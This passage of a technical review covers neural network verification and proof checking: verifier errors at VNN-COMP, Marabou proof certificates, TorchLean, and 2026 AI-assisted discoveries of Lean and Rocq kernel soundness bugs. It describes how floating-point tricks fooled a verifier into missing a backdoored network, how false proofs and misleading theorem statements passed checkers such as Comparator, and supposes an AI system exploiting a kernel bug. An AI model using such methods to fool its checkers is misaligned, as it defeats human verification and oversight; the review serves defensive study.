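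Learned certificates rarely contain pooling layers. No verifier wrongly returned "verified" on the plain ReLU networks without pooling, which had 137 of the planted counterexamples. But the verifiers often returned no verdict within the 100-second limit, so this is only modest evidence that they are sound on such networks. Marabou's errors are more worrying for certificates, since ten of them were on a network with tanh activations, which many learned certificates use.

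### Wrong answers in competition

The annual competition VNN-COMP tests verifiers on thousands of problems. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150, so the developers have a strong reason to avoid errors. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results for 13 tools. Five of them, including PyRAT, had no penalties in the main track. These are the other eight:

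| Tool | Problems solved | Penalties | Where most penalties occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | Text classification |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 | Distorted images of digits |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 | Logic puzzles encoded as networks |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | Text classification |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 | Image-generating networks |
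| Agate | 254 | 955 | Text classification |

These counts combine false "verified" verdicts with reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample. Only the first kind could make an unsafe system look safe. Agate, which its developer describes as an early implementation, received no credit for any counterexample, so many of its penalties are probably of the second kind. The counts can also miss errors, because a false "verified" verdict is penalized only if another tool finds a counterexample or the benchmark was built with known answers. The winner's only penalty came on SoundnessBench, a benchmark its own team had proposed.

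The cersyve benchmark consists of neural safety certificates for systems with two to six dimensions. Six of its 12 problems have valid certificates and six have violations. Three tools solved all 12. Agate had six penalties and nnenum had one. The ten other tools that took part gave 90 correct answers and no wrong ones. This is the most direct evidence on learned certificates, and it favours the solvers, although 12 problems are too few to reveal rare errors.

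The tool in second place, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 problems without a penalty. Its developer calls it "vibe-coded", which normally means that an AI system wrote most of the code. Despite its excellent record, users cannot assume that anyone has read the code closely.

### When the verdict depends on rounding

Tiny numerical differences can determine whether an answer counts as wrong. At the 2025 neural network verification competition, the organisers found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines rounded differently. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, therefore scored the same runs twice. The tools had 62 penalties when a counterexample had to break the property exactly, and 495 when it could fall short by up to 0.000001.

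All 433 additional penalties were for "verified" verdicts, 382 of them from SobolBox. The networks came within a millionth of breaking the property, so rounding could decide the outcome, but this does not prove that the verdicts were false. A certificate with a larger margin would not be sensitive to rounding in this way.

Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for 2026. The old rules allowed a tolerance, which effectively changed the property being checked, so one tool could prove a property, another could present a counterexample, and both could count as correct. Now a counterexample can overturn a "verified" verdict only if it meets the original conditions exactly in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that misses the conditions on the network's output by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points for the tool that found it, but the other tools lose no points.

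Rounding errors are more dangerous when someone designs a network to exploit them. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, because the result has no room for the last digit. The sum 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is therefore 0 or 1 depending on the order of the steps. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues used such effects to build networks that a leading verifier wrongly judged robust. The verifier was "complete", meaning that it would always reach the right answer in exact arithmetic. The researchers also built a network with a backdoor that the verifier missed. Making very small random changes to the weights defeated this attack, but they expect that others are possible.

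An engineer checking an ordinary ReLU certificate with a good margin therefore has little reason to expect a false verdict from the best solvers. The risk is much higher when the network has an unusual layer, a condition barely holds, or the supplier wants to deceive the checker. A long record of correct answers on ordinary problems is weak evidence that a solver will be right in those cases. The organisers of both competitions say they eventually want to require a proof with every "verified" answer.

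## How a proof about a neural network is checked, and at what cost

Since 2022, solvers for ReLU networks have been able to write proofs of their "verified" answers. Each step of such a proof is simple arithmetic, but there can be many thousands of steps, and checking a proof with exact arithmetic has taken far longer than finding it.

### A proof with one equation

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues use a very small network as an example in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024). It has two inputs x₁ and x₂, two ReLU neurons and one output y. Let z₁ and z₂ be the inputs to the neurons, and f₁ and f₂ their outputs. With everything on one side, the network's equations are

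1. 2x₁ + x₂ − z₁ = 0
2. −x₁ + x₂ − z₂ = 0
3. −f₁ + 2f₂ − y = 0

together with the ReLU constraints f₁ = max(0, z₁) and f₂ = max(0, z₂). Both inputs are between 0 and 1. Can y be 4 or more?

ReLU outputs are never negative, so f₁ ≥ 0. z₂ is at most 1 by equation 2, so f₂ ≤ 1. If y ≥ 4, the left-hand side of equation 3 is at most −0 + 2 · 1 − 4 = −2, so it cannot equal zero. Therefore, no input produces an output of y ≥ 4. The whole proof object is the vector (0, 0, 1), which stands for zero copies of equations 1 and 2 and one copy of equation 3.

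Such a vector is called a Farkas vector, after a lemma about linear systems. Suppose the variables v must satisfy A · v = 0 and stay between lower bounds l and upper bounds u. By the lemma, either the system has a solution or there is a vector w for which wᵀAv is negative at every v within the bounds, but not both, because any solution would make wᵀAv zero. Solvers that use the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, can build w from the steps of their search.

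The vector can be slightly wrong and still be a proof. With (0, 0.000001, 1), the left-hand side gains 0.000001 · (−x₁ + x₂ − z₂), which is at most 0.000002 because z₂ is at least −1. The total is then at most −1.999998, still negative. A solver can therefore use floating-point arithmetic to find a vector that passes an exact check, as long as the contradiction has some margin.

### Case splits and lemmas

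A Farkas vector covers only linear constraints, and a ReLU is not linear. Suppose the question is whether y can be 1.5 or more. The same calculation now gives at most 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is no contradiction. In fact, setting f₂ = 1, y = 2 and everything else to zero satisfies all three equations and all the bounds. It breaks only the ReLU constraint, since a neuron with input 0 should output 0. The solver therefore splits the problem into two cases:

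- If the second neuron is inactive, f₂ = 0. The left-hand side of equation 3 is then at most −1.5, so (0, 0, 1) proves this case.
- If the second neuron is active, f₂ = z₂. Also f₁ = z₁, because z₁ is never negative. Substituting both into equation 3 gives −4x₁ + x₂ − y = 0, whose left-hand side is at most 0 + 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

In the active case, the Farkas vector records the substitution as a list of multipliers. These are −1, 2 and 1 for the three equations, −1 for z₁ − f₁ = 0 and 2 for z₂ − f₂ = 0. Adding the multiplied equations cancels all the neuron variables, leaving only the two inputs and y.

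*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added proofs of this form to the solver Marabou. Marabou's search splits the problem into cases, forming a tree whose leaves are the cases it does not split further. The proof copies this tree and stores a Farkas vector at each leaf.

To avoid splits, solvers also derive tighter bounds. Some of these follow from the equations alone, and a Farkas vector can prove them. Others depend on a ReLU, and the proof records them as lemmas. For example, suppose a neuron's input and output are both at most 7, and the solver derives that the output is at most 5. A ReLU's output is never less than its input, so the input is at most 5 too. The lemma consists of the name of this rule and a vector that proves the bound on the output. Marabou uses eight such rules.

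A search can tighten bounds many thousands of times, and storing a proof of each tightening would use too much memory. Marabou therefore keeps only one vector for each variable's current lower bound and one for its current upper bound. Whenever a bound improves, Marabou recalculates that bound's vector so that it refers directly to the bounds at the start of the current case. With n variables and m equations, this takes 2nm numbers, however often the bounds change.

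### What the checker computes

The checker goes through the tree from the root:

1. At the root, it compares the equations, bounds and ReLU constraints with the original query.
2. At each split, it confirms that the two branches are the active and inactive cases of one neuron in the query.
3. At each lemma, it confirms that the rule is on the permitted list and that the vector proves the bound the rule starts from. It then updates the bound that the rule tightens.
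4. At each leaf, it multiplies each equation by its entry in the vector and adds the results, which gives one coefficient per variable. It replaces each variable with its upper bound if the coefficient is positive and its lower bound if it is negative. The leaf passes only if the total is below zero.

If all of these checks pass, the query has no solution. A solution would satisfy one of the two cases at every split, so it would satisfy all the constraints at some leaf. The combined equation at that leaf would equal zero, but the check has shown that it is negative.

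None of these steps requires solving an equation or even dividing.

The system determines how much of a barrier certificate such a proof can cover. If the starting and unsafe sets are boxes and B is a ReLU network, conditions 1 and 2 are queries of this kind. A violation of condition 1 is a strict inequality, B > 0, and Desmartin and colleagues give a version of the lemma for strict inequalities. Condition 3 is harder because the rate of change on each linear piece of B is w · f(x), where w is now the slope of B, and this is linear only if the system's equations are. For a nonlinear system, another method has to enclose the motion between linear bounds, and those bounds need their own proof. Isac and colleagues left networks with tanh activations to future work.

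### Why some proofs must be long

An input that makes a network violate a safety property is a short proof of the violation. For reasons from complexity theory, some safe networks probably have no equally short proof of their safety.

Some ReLU networks without a violation probably have no short proof of that fact that a computer can check quickly. Here "short" means that the proof's length grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has such a proof, and coNP is the class in which every "no" has one. Deciding whether a ReLU network has a violation is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. If every network without a violation had such a proof, this problem would also be in coNP. Every other problem in NP would then be in coNP too, and the two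 classes would be equal. Whether they are equal is an open question, but most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

The length of a Marabou proof comes from its splits. Each split can double the number of leaves, so 30 neurons that the solver can settle only by splitting could produce 2³⁰ leaves, about a billion.

However, this limit applies to the worst case, and engineers don't have to certify the worst network. If the proof for the first network is too long, they can train another, perhaps with a larger margin.

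### Marabou's proofs in practice

Isac and colleagues tested their method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. They checked four properties of each network, and Marabou reported no violation for 113 of the 180 queries. Those 113 proofs had over 1.46 million leaves, or about 12,900 each on average. If each leaf's vector had 300 entries, an average proof would contain about four million numbers.

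Writing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the queries. But Marabou could not yet write proofs for all of its methods of tightening bounds, so Isac and colleagues turned off the unsupported ones. The slowdown compared with Marabou at its fastest may therefore be more than 5.7%.

The checker rejected 77 of the leaves, only 0.005% of the total, but a single failed leaf makes a proof incomplete, so 16 of the 113 queries lacked a full proof. Isac and colleagues gave the 77 failed cases to the SMT solver cvc5, which took less than 20 seconds on each to confirm that it had no solution. Marabou had therefore reached the right verdicts but produced incorrect vectors, probably because of rounding. For those 16 queries, cvc5 must also be trusted unless it supplies a proof that the checker can read.

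The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the query and tightens bounds before the proof begins. In the example above, suppose f₂ could really reach 3, but faulty preprocessing set its upper bound to 1. The vector (0, 0, 1) would still pass the check, although with the correct bound the left-hand side could reach 2 and there would be no contradiction.

### A checker with a proved core

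Marabou's original checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so a rounding error could make a slightly positive total slightly negative. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a replacement, Imarabou, in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. Imarabou calculates with exact numbers, and the program that runs is the same one they proved theorems about.

The checker's soundness depends on a correct leaf check, splits whose two cases cover everything, and valid lemma rules. Desmartin and colleagues proved in Imandra that if a leaf passes the check, its linear constraints have no solution (the "certified core"). They also proved that every solution of a ReLU constraint falls into one of its two cases, and that each of the eight lemma rules is valid. Imandra found the proofs for the lemma rules automatically.

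The 2024 version did not combine these results into a single theorem that Imarabou accepts a proof tree only if the query has no solution, so a programming error in the code connecting the proved parts could still make the checker unsound. For example, the program might pass the wrong bounds from a split to one of its branches, and the leaf check would then correctly check a different problem from the intended one. Users also have to trust Imandra and the program that converts Marabou's output.

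| | Marabou's C++ checker | Imarabou (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Floating point | Exact |
| Machine-checked proof of the leaf check | No | Yes |
| Machine-checked proof of the whole checker | No | No |
| Average time per proof, robot navigation | 0.05 s | 106 s |

Imarabou and the C++ checker both accepted all 90 proofs about a network that steers a small robot. Imarabou took more than two and a half hours to check the set, about 2,000 times as long as the C++ checker, which took less than five seconds. Marabou took an average of about 0.92 seconds to solve a query and write its proof, so checking a proof with Imarabou took over 100 times as long as finding it. At the same ratio between the checkers, a proof that takes the C++ checker one minute would take Imarabou about 35 hours.

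These times are probably longer than a trustworthy checker needs. Exact arithmetic is slower than floating point, but Desmartin and colleagues believe that much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make the proofs easier, and they expect faster ones to help. Even 106 seconds is a short time for a certificate that an engineer checks once before a machine goes into service. It is a bigger problem in a training loop that may check many candidates, although the loop could use the fast checker and leave the slow one for the final candidate.

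### Certificates made of fractions

Another proposal is to have solvers export fractions instead of floating-point numbers. Gokavarapu (2025), in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*, writes all constraints as inequalities Av ≤ b. A proof that they have no solution is a list y of non-negative fractions with

yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

The question about y ≥ 4 needs four inequalities:

| Inequality | Copies |
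|---|---|
| f₁ − 2f₂ + y ≤ 0 | 1 |
| −f₁ ≤ 0 | 1 |
| f₂ ≤ 1 | 2 |
| −y ≤ −4 | 1 |

Adding up the inequalities cancels all the variables and gives 0 ≤ −2, which is false. A similar list can prove a lemma. If the combined left-hand sides equal some expression and the combined right-hand sides equal 5, the expression is at most 5.

Gokavarapu proves that a list with at most d + 1 non-zero entries is always enough, where d is the number of variables. The network above has seven variables, so no proof for a single case needs more than eight non-zero entries, even if the solver has added hundreds of inequalities. The limit applies to each case separately, so it doesn't reduce the number of cases.

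This format is stricter than Marabou's because it requires yᵀA to be exactly zero. If a rounding error leaves a small multiple of some variable, the checker rejects the list. Marabou's checker would replace that variable with its bound and accept the leaf if the total were still negative. A solver that uses floating-point arithmetic therefore has to repair its output before exporting it, as with the numerical sums of squares in the previous section.

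Checking one list is fast. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that the time grows only linearly with the number of non-zero entries in A and the length of the fractions. The paper supports its design with a worked example and makes no claims about performance, which leaves open how well the approach would work on large networks.

### Removing unused lemmas

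Solvers record many lemmas that the final proof never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that removes them while the solver is still running. When the solver finishes a leaf, the program checks which bounds the Farkas vector uses. For (0, 0, 1) in the example, these are the lower bounds of f₁ and y and the upper bound of f₂. If a lemma produced one of these bounds, the program keeps the lemma and repeats the analysis on the lemma's own vector. A lemma about the upper bound of z₁ would not be used here, so the program could delete it unless another leaf needed it.

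A further step looks for smaller sets of lemmas that still prove the same result. The best version reduced the size of proofs by 37% to 82% on average, depending on the benchmark, and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. It added 7% to 20% to the solver's running time. A few more splits can cancel out these reductions. Making a proof 82% smaller shrinks it by a factor of about 5.6, but three more splits on every branch make the tree eight times larger.

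### TorchLean

Marabou's proofs are about a list of equations that another program must extract from the network. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) is an attempt to bring the network, its training and its verification into one system. It is built in Lean, a proof assistant that meets the de Bruijn criterion. A user defines a network much as in the PyTorch library, and TorchLean converts it into a graph of basic operations. Lean contains a mathematical definition of each operation, so the graph G stands for a precise function, ⟦G⟧.

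External solvers can suggest bounds for this function, and a checker in Lean then recalculates them. The aim is a theorem of the form

checkCert(G, Φ, C) = true ⟹ Φ(⟦G⟧).

In words, if the checker accepts the certificate C, the function has the property Φ, whichever program produced C. George and colleagues call this the "intended theorem shape", and how much of it they have proved varies between applications. Much depends on the arithmetic, for which TorchLean has several options:

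| Arithmetic | Purpose | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Exact real numbers | Stating and proving theorems | Lean |
| Intervals and linear bounds | Bounding a network's outputs | Lean, for the rules that have proofs |
| Real numbers with rounding after each step | Theorems about rounding errors | That the rounding model fits the machine |
| IEEE32Exec, a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit floating point | Running a network with arithmetic that Lean can reason about | That the hardware behaves like the model |
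| Arb/FLINT | Bounds on functions such as exponentials | An external library |
| Lean's built-in floating point | Fast calculation | Runtime code that the kernel cannot examine |
| Graphics-card code | Faster calculation | Unverified code outside Lean |

The largest published comparison between TorchLean's checker and an outside solver uses 30 properties of networks that recognise handwritten digits. The α-CROWN method computes linear bounds and tightens them as much as possible.

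| Program | Method | Properties verified | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean | Intervals | 0 of 30 | 6.05 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds | 6 of 30 | 22.60 s |
| Lean | Linear bounds with adjustment | 6 of 30 | 14.21 s |
| External solver, processor | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 8.39 s |
| External solver, graphics card | α-CROWN | 13 of 30 | 7.67 s |

George and colleagues describe the Lean results as verified, but for these tests the checker calculated the bounds with Lean's built-in floating point. The kernel cannot calculate with these numbers or prove anything about them without extra assumptions. Anyone who accepts the six results therefore assumes that the runtime does the arithmetic correctly and that rounding errors never push a bound past the true value. Accepting the results also means trusting a Python script that converts the network and the property into a file that Lean can read. The guarantee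 is weaker than a theorem accepted by the kernel, and in one respect weaker than that of Imarabou, which uses exact arithmetic.

At least seven of the external solver's 13 results were not confirmed in Lean. George and colleagues trust such results only once the Lean checker has repeated the calculation. Requiring that check would therefore have eliminated more than half of the verified properties, even though the time was similar.

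Checking is much faster for simple networks. A linear classifier of handwritten digits labelled 349 of 360 test images correctly, and the checker confirmed for 318 of them that no change of up to 0.02 in each input could alter the answer. Each check took 0.032 milliseconds on average. A linear classifier has no neurons to split on, so the checker needs only one inequality per competing digit.

Another experiment shows how much avoiding the built-in floating point slows computation. George and colleagues trained a controller together with a Lyapunov function, then searched for states that violate the Lyapunov conditions. One round of this search with ten candidate states took about 0.015 seconds in Python. In TorchLean with IEEE32Exec it took about 1,212 seconds (20 minutes), or about 80,000 times as long. Nine of the ten candidates showed a violation in Python, and seven did in TorchLean.

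Both times are for a search for counterexamples, not for checking a proof. An engineer could run that search in Python and use the slow arithmetic only for the final check. But the final check would still need arithmetic that can be reasoned about in Lean, and covering a whole region of states could take many more calculations than searching ten candidates.

### Verifying part of the verifier

If a solver does not write proofs, its developers can try to prove the solver itself correct. This is nearly infeasible for a mature solver, but they can start with one part. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for VERAPAK, a neural-network verifier written in Python. VERAPAK cuts the input space into boxes and sends each one to another verifier. If that verifier can't decide, VERAPAK cuts the box again. The partitioning engine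 does the cutting, and it must not lose any piece of the input space.

Davis and colleagues modelled this part in Dafny, a language for writing programs together with proofs. For example, cutting each side of a rectangle 10 units wide and 8 high into four should produce 16 boxes of 2.5 by 2 units. The proof shows that every box lies inside the original, that no two overlap except at their edges, and that their volumes add up to the original volume. Together, these facts imply that no piece is missing.

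There is also a proof that VERAPAK always stops. Repeated cuts eventually make a box so thin that no floating-point number fits between its sides, which limits the number of cuts. With 32-bit numbers, a square of side 1 allows at most 298 successive halvings. No computer could work through all the boxes that so many cuts can produce, so the proof doesn't guarantee that VERAPAK stops within a useful time.

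The model has about 400 lines, of which about 100 describe the algorithm and the rest help the proof. Dafny checks it in 2 minutes and 8 seconds. The cost is therefore low, and users pay it only once instead of for every query, but the proof leaves a lot to trust:

- Dafny relies on the SMT solver Z3 to check the proof, so Z3 is in the trusted base.
- The proof assumes that the verifier that judges each box is sound. VERAPAK can use different verifiers for this, and most of the difficult mathematics happens there.
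- It also assumes that a sorting function from the Python library NumPy works correctly.
- The model uses exact real numbers, while the Python program uses floating point.

Davis and colleagues connected the model with the Python program by running each function on 100,000 random inputs and testing the properties they had proved. They found no violations. But the tests allowed a relative error of 0.0001, so two volumes could differ by 0.01% and still count as equal. The dangerous wedge in the disc example covered 0.1% of all directions, only ten times that tolerance. The tests could therefore miss a small gap between boxes, although with random inputs they would be unlikely to miss a large or frequent one.

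### The query behind the proof

All of these proofs also depend on the files that state the query. Most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file and the property from a VNN-LIB file. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither format formally defines what its files mean. The ONNX documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence, with no formula. Two programs can therefore read the same file differently, and nobody can prove that either reading is correct.

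VNN-LIB also requires users to negate the property themselves. For condition 2, the query must specify an unsafe state with B ≤ 0, and a user who writes B ≥ 0 by mistake checks the wrong states. Such errors are hard to spot in long files, and Cordeiro and colleagues mention a property that takes one line of mathematics but a few thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

Newer languages make queries shorter and easier to read. One of them, Vehicle, lets users state a property once, send it to a solver and then use the result in a proof about the whole system. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes such proofs in several proof assistants. It leaves the checking of solvers' proofs to future work, so these proofs assume that the solver's verdict is correct.

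## Whether small checkers withstand deliberate attack

Trust in a proof assistant's kernel rests partly on its record, and most of that record comes from people trying to prove true theorems. In 2026, researchers began using AI systems to search kernels for bugs and found many. These searches usually aim for a proof of False, the statement that never holds. Anything follows from False, so a supplier with a proof of it could also "prove" that any drone is safe.

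### The bugs found in 2026

In March, Stérin used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to look for proofs of False in Rocq and Lean. The search turned up seven in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, and some in independent Lean checkers. Experts did not help equally with the two systems, so these counts are not a fair comparison between them.

Lean's count stayed at zero for four months. Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026 describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel did not check for undefined variables in the body of one kind of definition. To exploit this, an attacker had to run a malicious program in the same process as the kernel. A Lean proof can include programs that run while Lean builds it, so this was possible, but such a program already had more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

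The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance, and Lean accepted it. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by 1 when odd. The kernel had skipped a type check on certain unused parameters of nested data types, as Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explains in a post of 1 August (de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

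The disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel skipped, but Kumar's copy was a week old and had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a type's name in one kind of expression, and the proof exploited this bug as well as the official kernel's. The nanoda bug was already public and fixed by then. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the bug report.

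Lean's notes of 10 August 2026 list 12 changes to the kernel, of which five fixed soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a sixth fixed a possible one. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more soundness bugs, found with the company's internal models, and Lean's notes of 21 August 2026 describe the fixes. In total, eight soundness bugs were fixed in about a month, including one in the runtime, the software that manages memory for Lean programs. Most of them were probably there in March, so a search may find nothing only because the searcher was not good enough.

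The table compares the official kernel with nanoda and lean4lean, a kernel Mario Carneiro wrote in Lean itself. It covers the Collatz bug and Selsam's three bugs.

| Fault in the official system | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped a type check in nested data types | Not affected, but the week-old copy had another bug | Same bug |
| Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier comparisons | Rejected both known exploits | Not reported |
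| Did not reject some malformed expressions when deciding whether they were propositions | Same bug | Believed not to be affected |
| A memory counter could overflow and corrupt data | Not affected | Not reported |

A false proof can pass without a bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short false proof that relies on a text-handling function whose compiled version could return a different result from its logical definition. This mismatch matters only if a proof uses native evaluation, which runs compiled code instead of reasoning about the definition and so adds the compiler to the trusted base. Lean lists native evaluation among a theorem's axioms, so a reader who checks them can spot it.

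### More kernels or a smaller kernel

De Moura concludes from the Collatz case that independent kernels still work, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs in two programs. However, users need current versions of both. A June talk (Lean, 2026) gave another reason to have several kernels. When two kernels disagree about a proof, the disagreement reveals a bug in at least one of them.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he writes that he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Storing proofs so that other programs can check them also takes a lot of memory. Paulson compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it doesn't start when the first car breaks down.

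Paulson would rather keep features out of the kernel. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for data types, and the Collatz bug was in those rules. In Isabelle and the HOL provers, code outside the kernel constructs data types from simpler principles. Under the LCF design, a mistake in that code can't create a false theorem.

The bugs fixed in August support both of them. At least two of the eight were in code that handles nested data types, which a HOL kernel does not contain. But a smaller kernel would not have prevented the memory bug. Moving data types out of Lean's kernel would also require a major redesign of a system whose main library, Mathlib, has over 270,000 theorems.

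Paulson's point about independent checkers weakened within weeks, when nanoda rejected both exploits of the equality bug. But OpenAI's models, not nanoda, discovered the bug, and nanoda's rejections show only that someone who had run it would have been protected.

Others object that small checkers have few users and auditors. Lean's editor extensions have over 250,000 installations, and an external checker is likely to have far fewer users. Stérin's search fits this objection, since it found faults in independent checkers but not in the official kernel. A weak extra checker does no harm if every checker must accept the proof, but it would under a rule that accepts any single positive verdict, as LLM2Cert does with its solvers.

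### When checkers share faults

The chance that two checkers are both vulnerable is the product of their individual chances only if their bugs are unrelated. Suppose each of two kernels has a 30% chance at any time of containing a bug that a capable attacker could find and use. If their bugs are unrelated, the chance that both are vulnerable is 9%.

Suppose that 10 of those 30 percentage points come from a fault that all the kernels share. The chance that two kernels are both vulnerable is then about 14%, and the chance that three all are is about 11%. Adding more kernels never brings the chance that all are vulnerable below 10%.

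The 2026 bugs show several ways in which checkers can come to share faults:

- **Copied code.** Lean4lean's code for data types is a port of the official kernel's, so it had the Collatz bug too. Running it as a third checker would probably not have stopped Kumar's proof.
- **The same mistake made twice.** Nanoda has its own code but also mishandled the malformed expressions in the table's third row.
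- **Shared libraries and runtimes.** Older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic with large numbers, have bugs that could make Lean accept false results. Kernels that don't use GMP would catch these.

An outdated checker is also easier to attack because its bugs are listed in public release notes. An attacker who knows which version a regulator runs can look up those bugs, and then needs to find a new one only in the regulator's other checker. The regulator therefore has to update every checker promptly. It should also keep the proofs it has accepted so that it can recheck them after each fix, which is useful even if independent checkers rarely find bugs themselves.

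*Lean4Lean* (2024), Carneiro's paper on the project, explains that ordinary testing is not enough to catch soundness bugs. They are rare and tend to occur where the developer never considered that something could go wrong, so nobody writes a test for them. The project therefore also aims to prove that the kernel follows Lean's logic. As of August 2026, the proof did not cover data types. De Moura expects that finishing that part would have exposed the Collatz bug.

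### Comparator

Comparator is a tool for checking proofs from people or AI systems that may be dishonest. The user writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file, and the supplier sends a proof. As the Lean reference manual explains, Comparator then does the following:

1. It builds the proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what malicious code can do.
2. It exports the proof as data.
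3. Outside the sandbox, it checks the format of the data and replays the proof with the kernel.
4. It confirms that the proved theorem matches the one in the challenge file.

The supplier's programs never run in the same process as the final check, so the bug that Hulin found could not get past Comparator. The Collatz bug could, because the kernel still accepted the false proof after export. Lean's notes of 28 July 2026 confirm this and urge anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda too. Of the five soundness bugs in the notes of 10 August, two affected Comparator users who did not also run an external checker.

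Users of Comparator have to trust the sandbox and the statement in the challenge file. Comparator at first used only the official kernel, but by December its online version ran six kernel checks. Even six checks cannot detect that a statement misrepresents the intended theorem. In an experiment with Comparator, described in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. When Lean subtracts a larger natural number from a smaller one, the result is 0. The altered statement used such a subtraction in place of an exact equation, so the primes 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 upwards. All six checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement as written is true.

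### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test of checkers for Lean. In late November 2026, it had 36 entries, some of them versions of the same program, in languages including Rust, Haskell, COBOL and TeX. Each entry had to reject 97 invalid proofs and accept 150 valid ones, but could decline any test that used a feature it did not support. The arena ranks entries first by how few invalid proofs they accept, and only then by wrongly rejected proofs and speed.

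| Checker | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs accepted | Valid proofs accepted | Processor time for Mathlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official kernel | 97 | 0 | 150 | 33.7 min |
| nanoda | 97 | 0 | 148 | 16.0 min |
| lean4lean | 97 | 0 | 143 | 40.3 min |
| con-leche | 94 | 0 | 144 | 17.0 min |
| con-ron | 94 | 0 | 144 | 9.55 min |

Nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one invalid proof, and the worst accepted six. The other 27 accepted none, but some of them declined many tests. Extra checks take little compute. The five kernels in the table together need less than two hours of processor time to check all of Mathlib.

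A perfect score is only weak evidence that a checker can resist a new attack, because anyone can download most of the tests and correct a program until it passes them. Developers also fix the official kernel whenever someone finds a bug, so it should pass tests for known bugs. The Arena is better at detecting checkers that repeat old mistakes.

### A kernel with a consistency proof

Con-leche and con-ron are part of the Lean developers' response to the attacks. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche as the first Lean kernel written in Lean and proved consistent. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the program and the proof under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO, which develops Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. False has no model, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it, provided set theory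 is consistent and the program runs as written.

This rules out programming mistakes in the kernel, such as a forgotten check, but not bugs in the compiler or the runtime. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and a verification tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is very unlikely to also exist in Rust's. Since October, one command has let users recheck a proof with the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption instead of giving a wrong answer.

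The argument is partly circular, because the official kernel checked con-leche's consistency proof. Appel and colleagues raised the same problem about soundness proofs for their own small checker. But a bug in the official kernel would matter here only if the consistency proof happened to depend on it or the AI system that wrote the proof had exploited it. Checking the proof with other kernels can reduce that risk. One of them, nanoda, accepts con-leche's code, which the Arena uses as one of its large tests.

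### Why bug counts mislead

Every major proof assistant has had soundness bugs. Carneiro noted in 2024 that Rocq had them from time to time, but that nobody had reported one in the kernel of Lean 3, an earlier version of Lean. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had them too and that a "new and monstrous bug" could appear tomorrow. The HOL provers have had a handful over several decades. Stérin's seven proofs of False in Rocq and the eight Lean bugs of July and August look much worse, but these numbers do not measure the same thing.

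The lists of known faults differ mainly because people have searched some systems harder than others. The AI searches described above concentrated on Rocq and Lean, so a short list for Isabelle or HOL Light may mean only that nobody has run a comparable search. Lean's list grew from zero to eight because the searchers improved. A popular system also has more users who might notice a fault.

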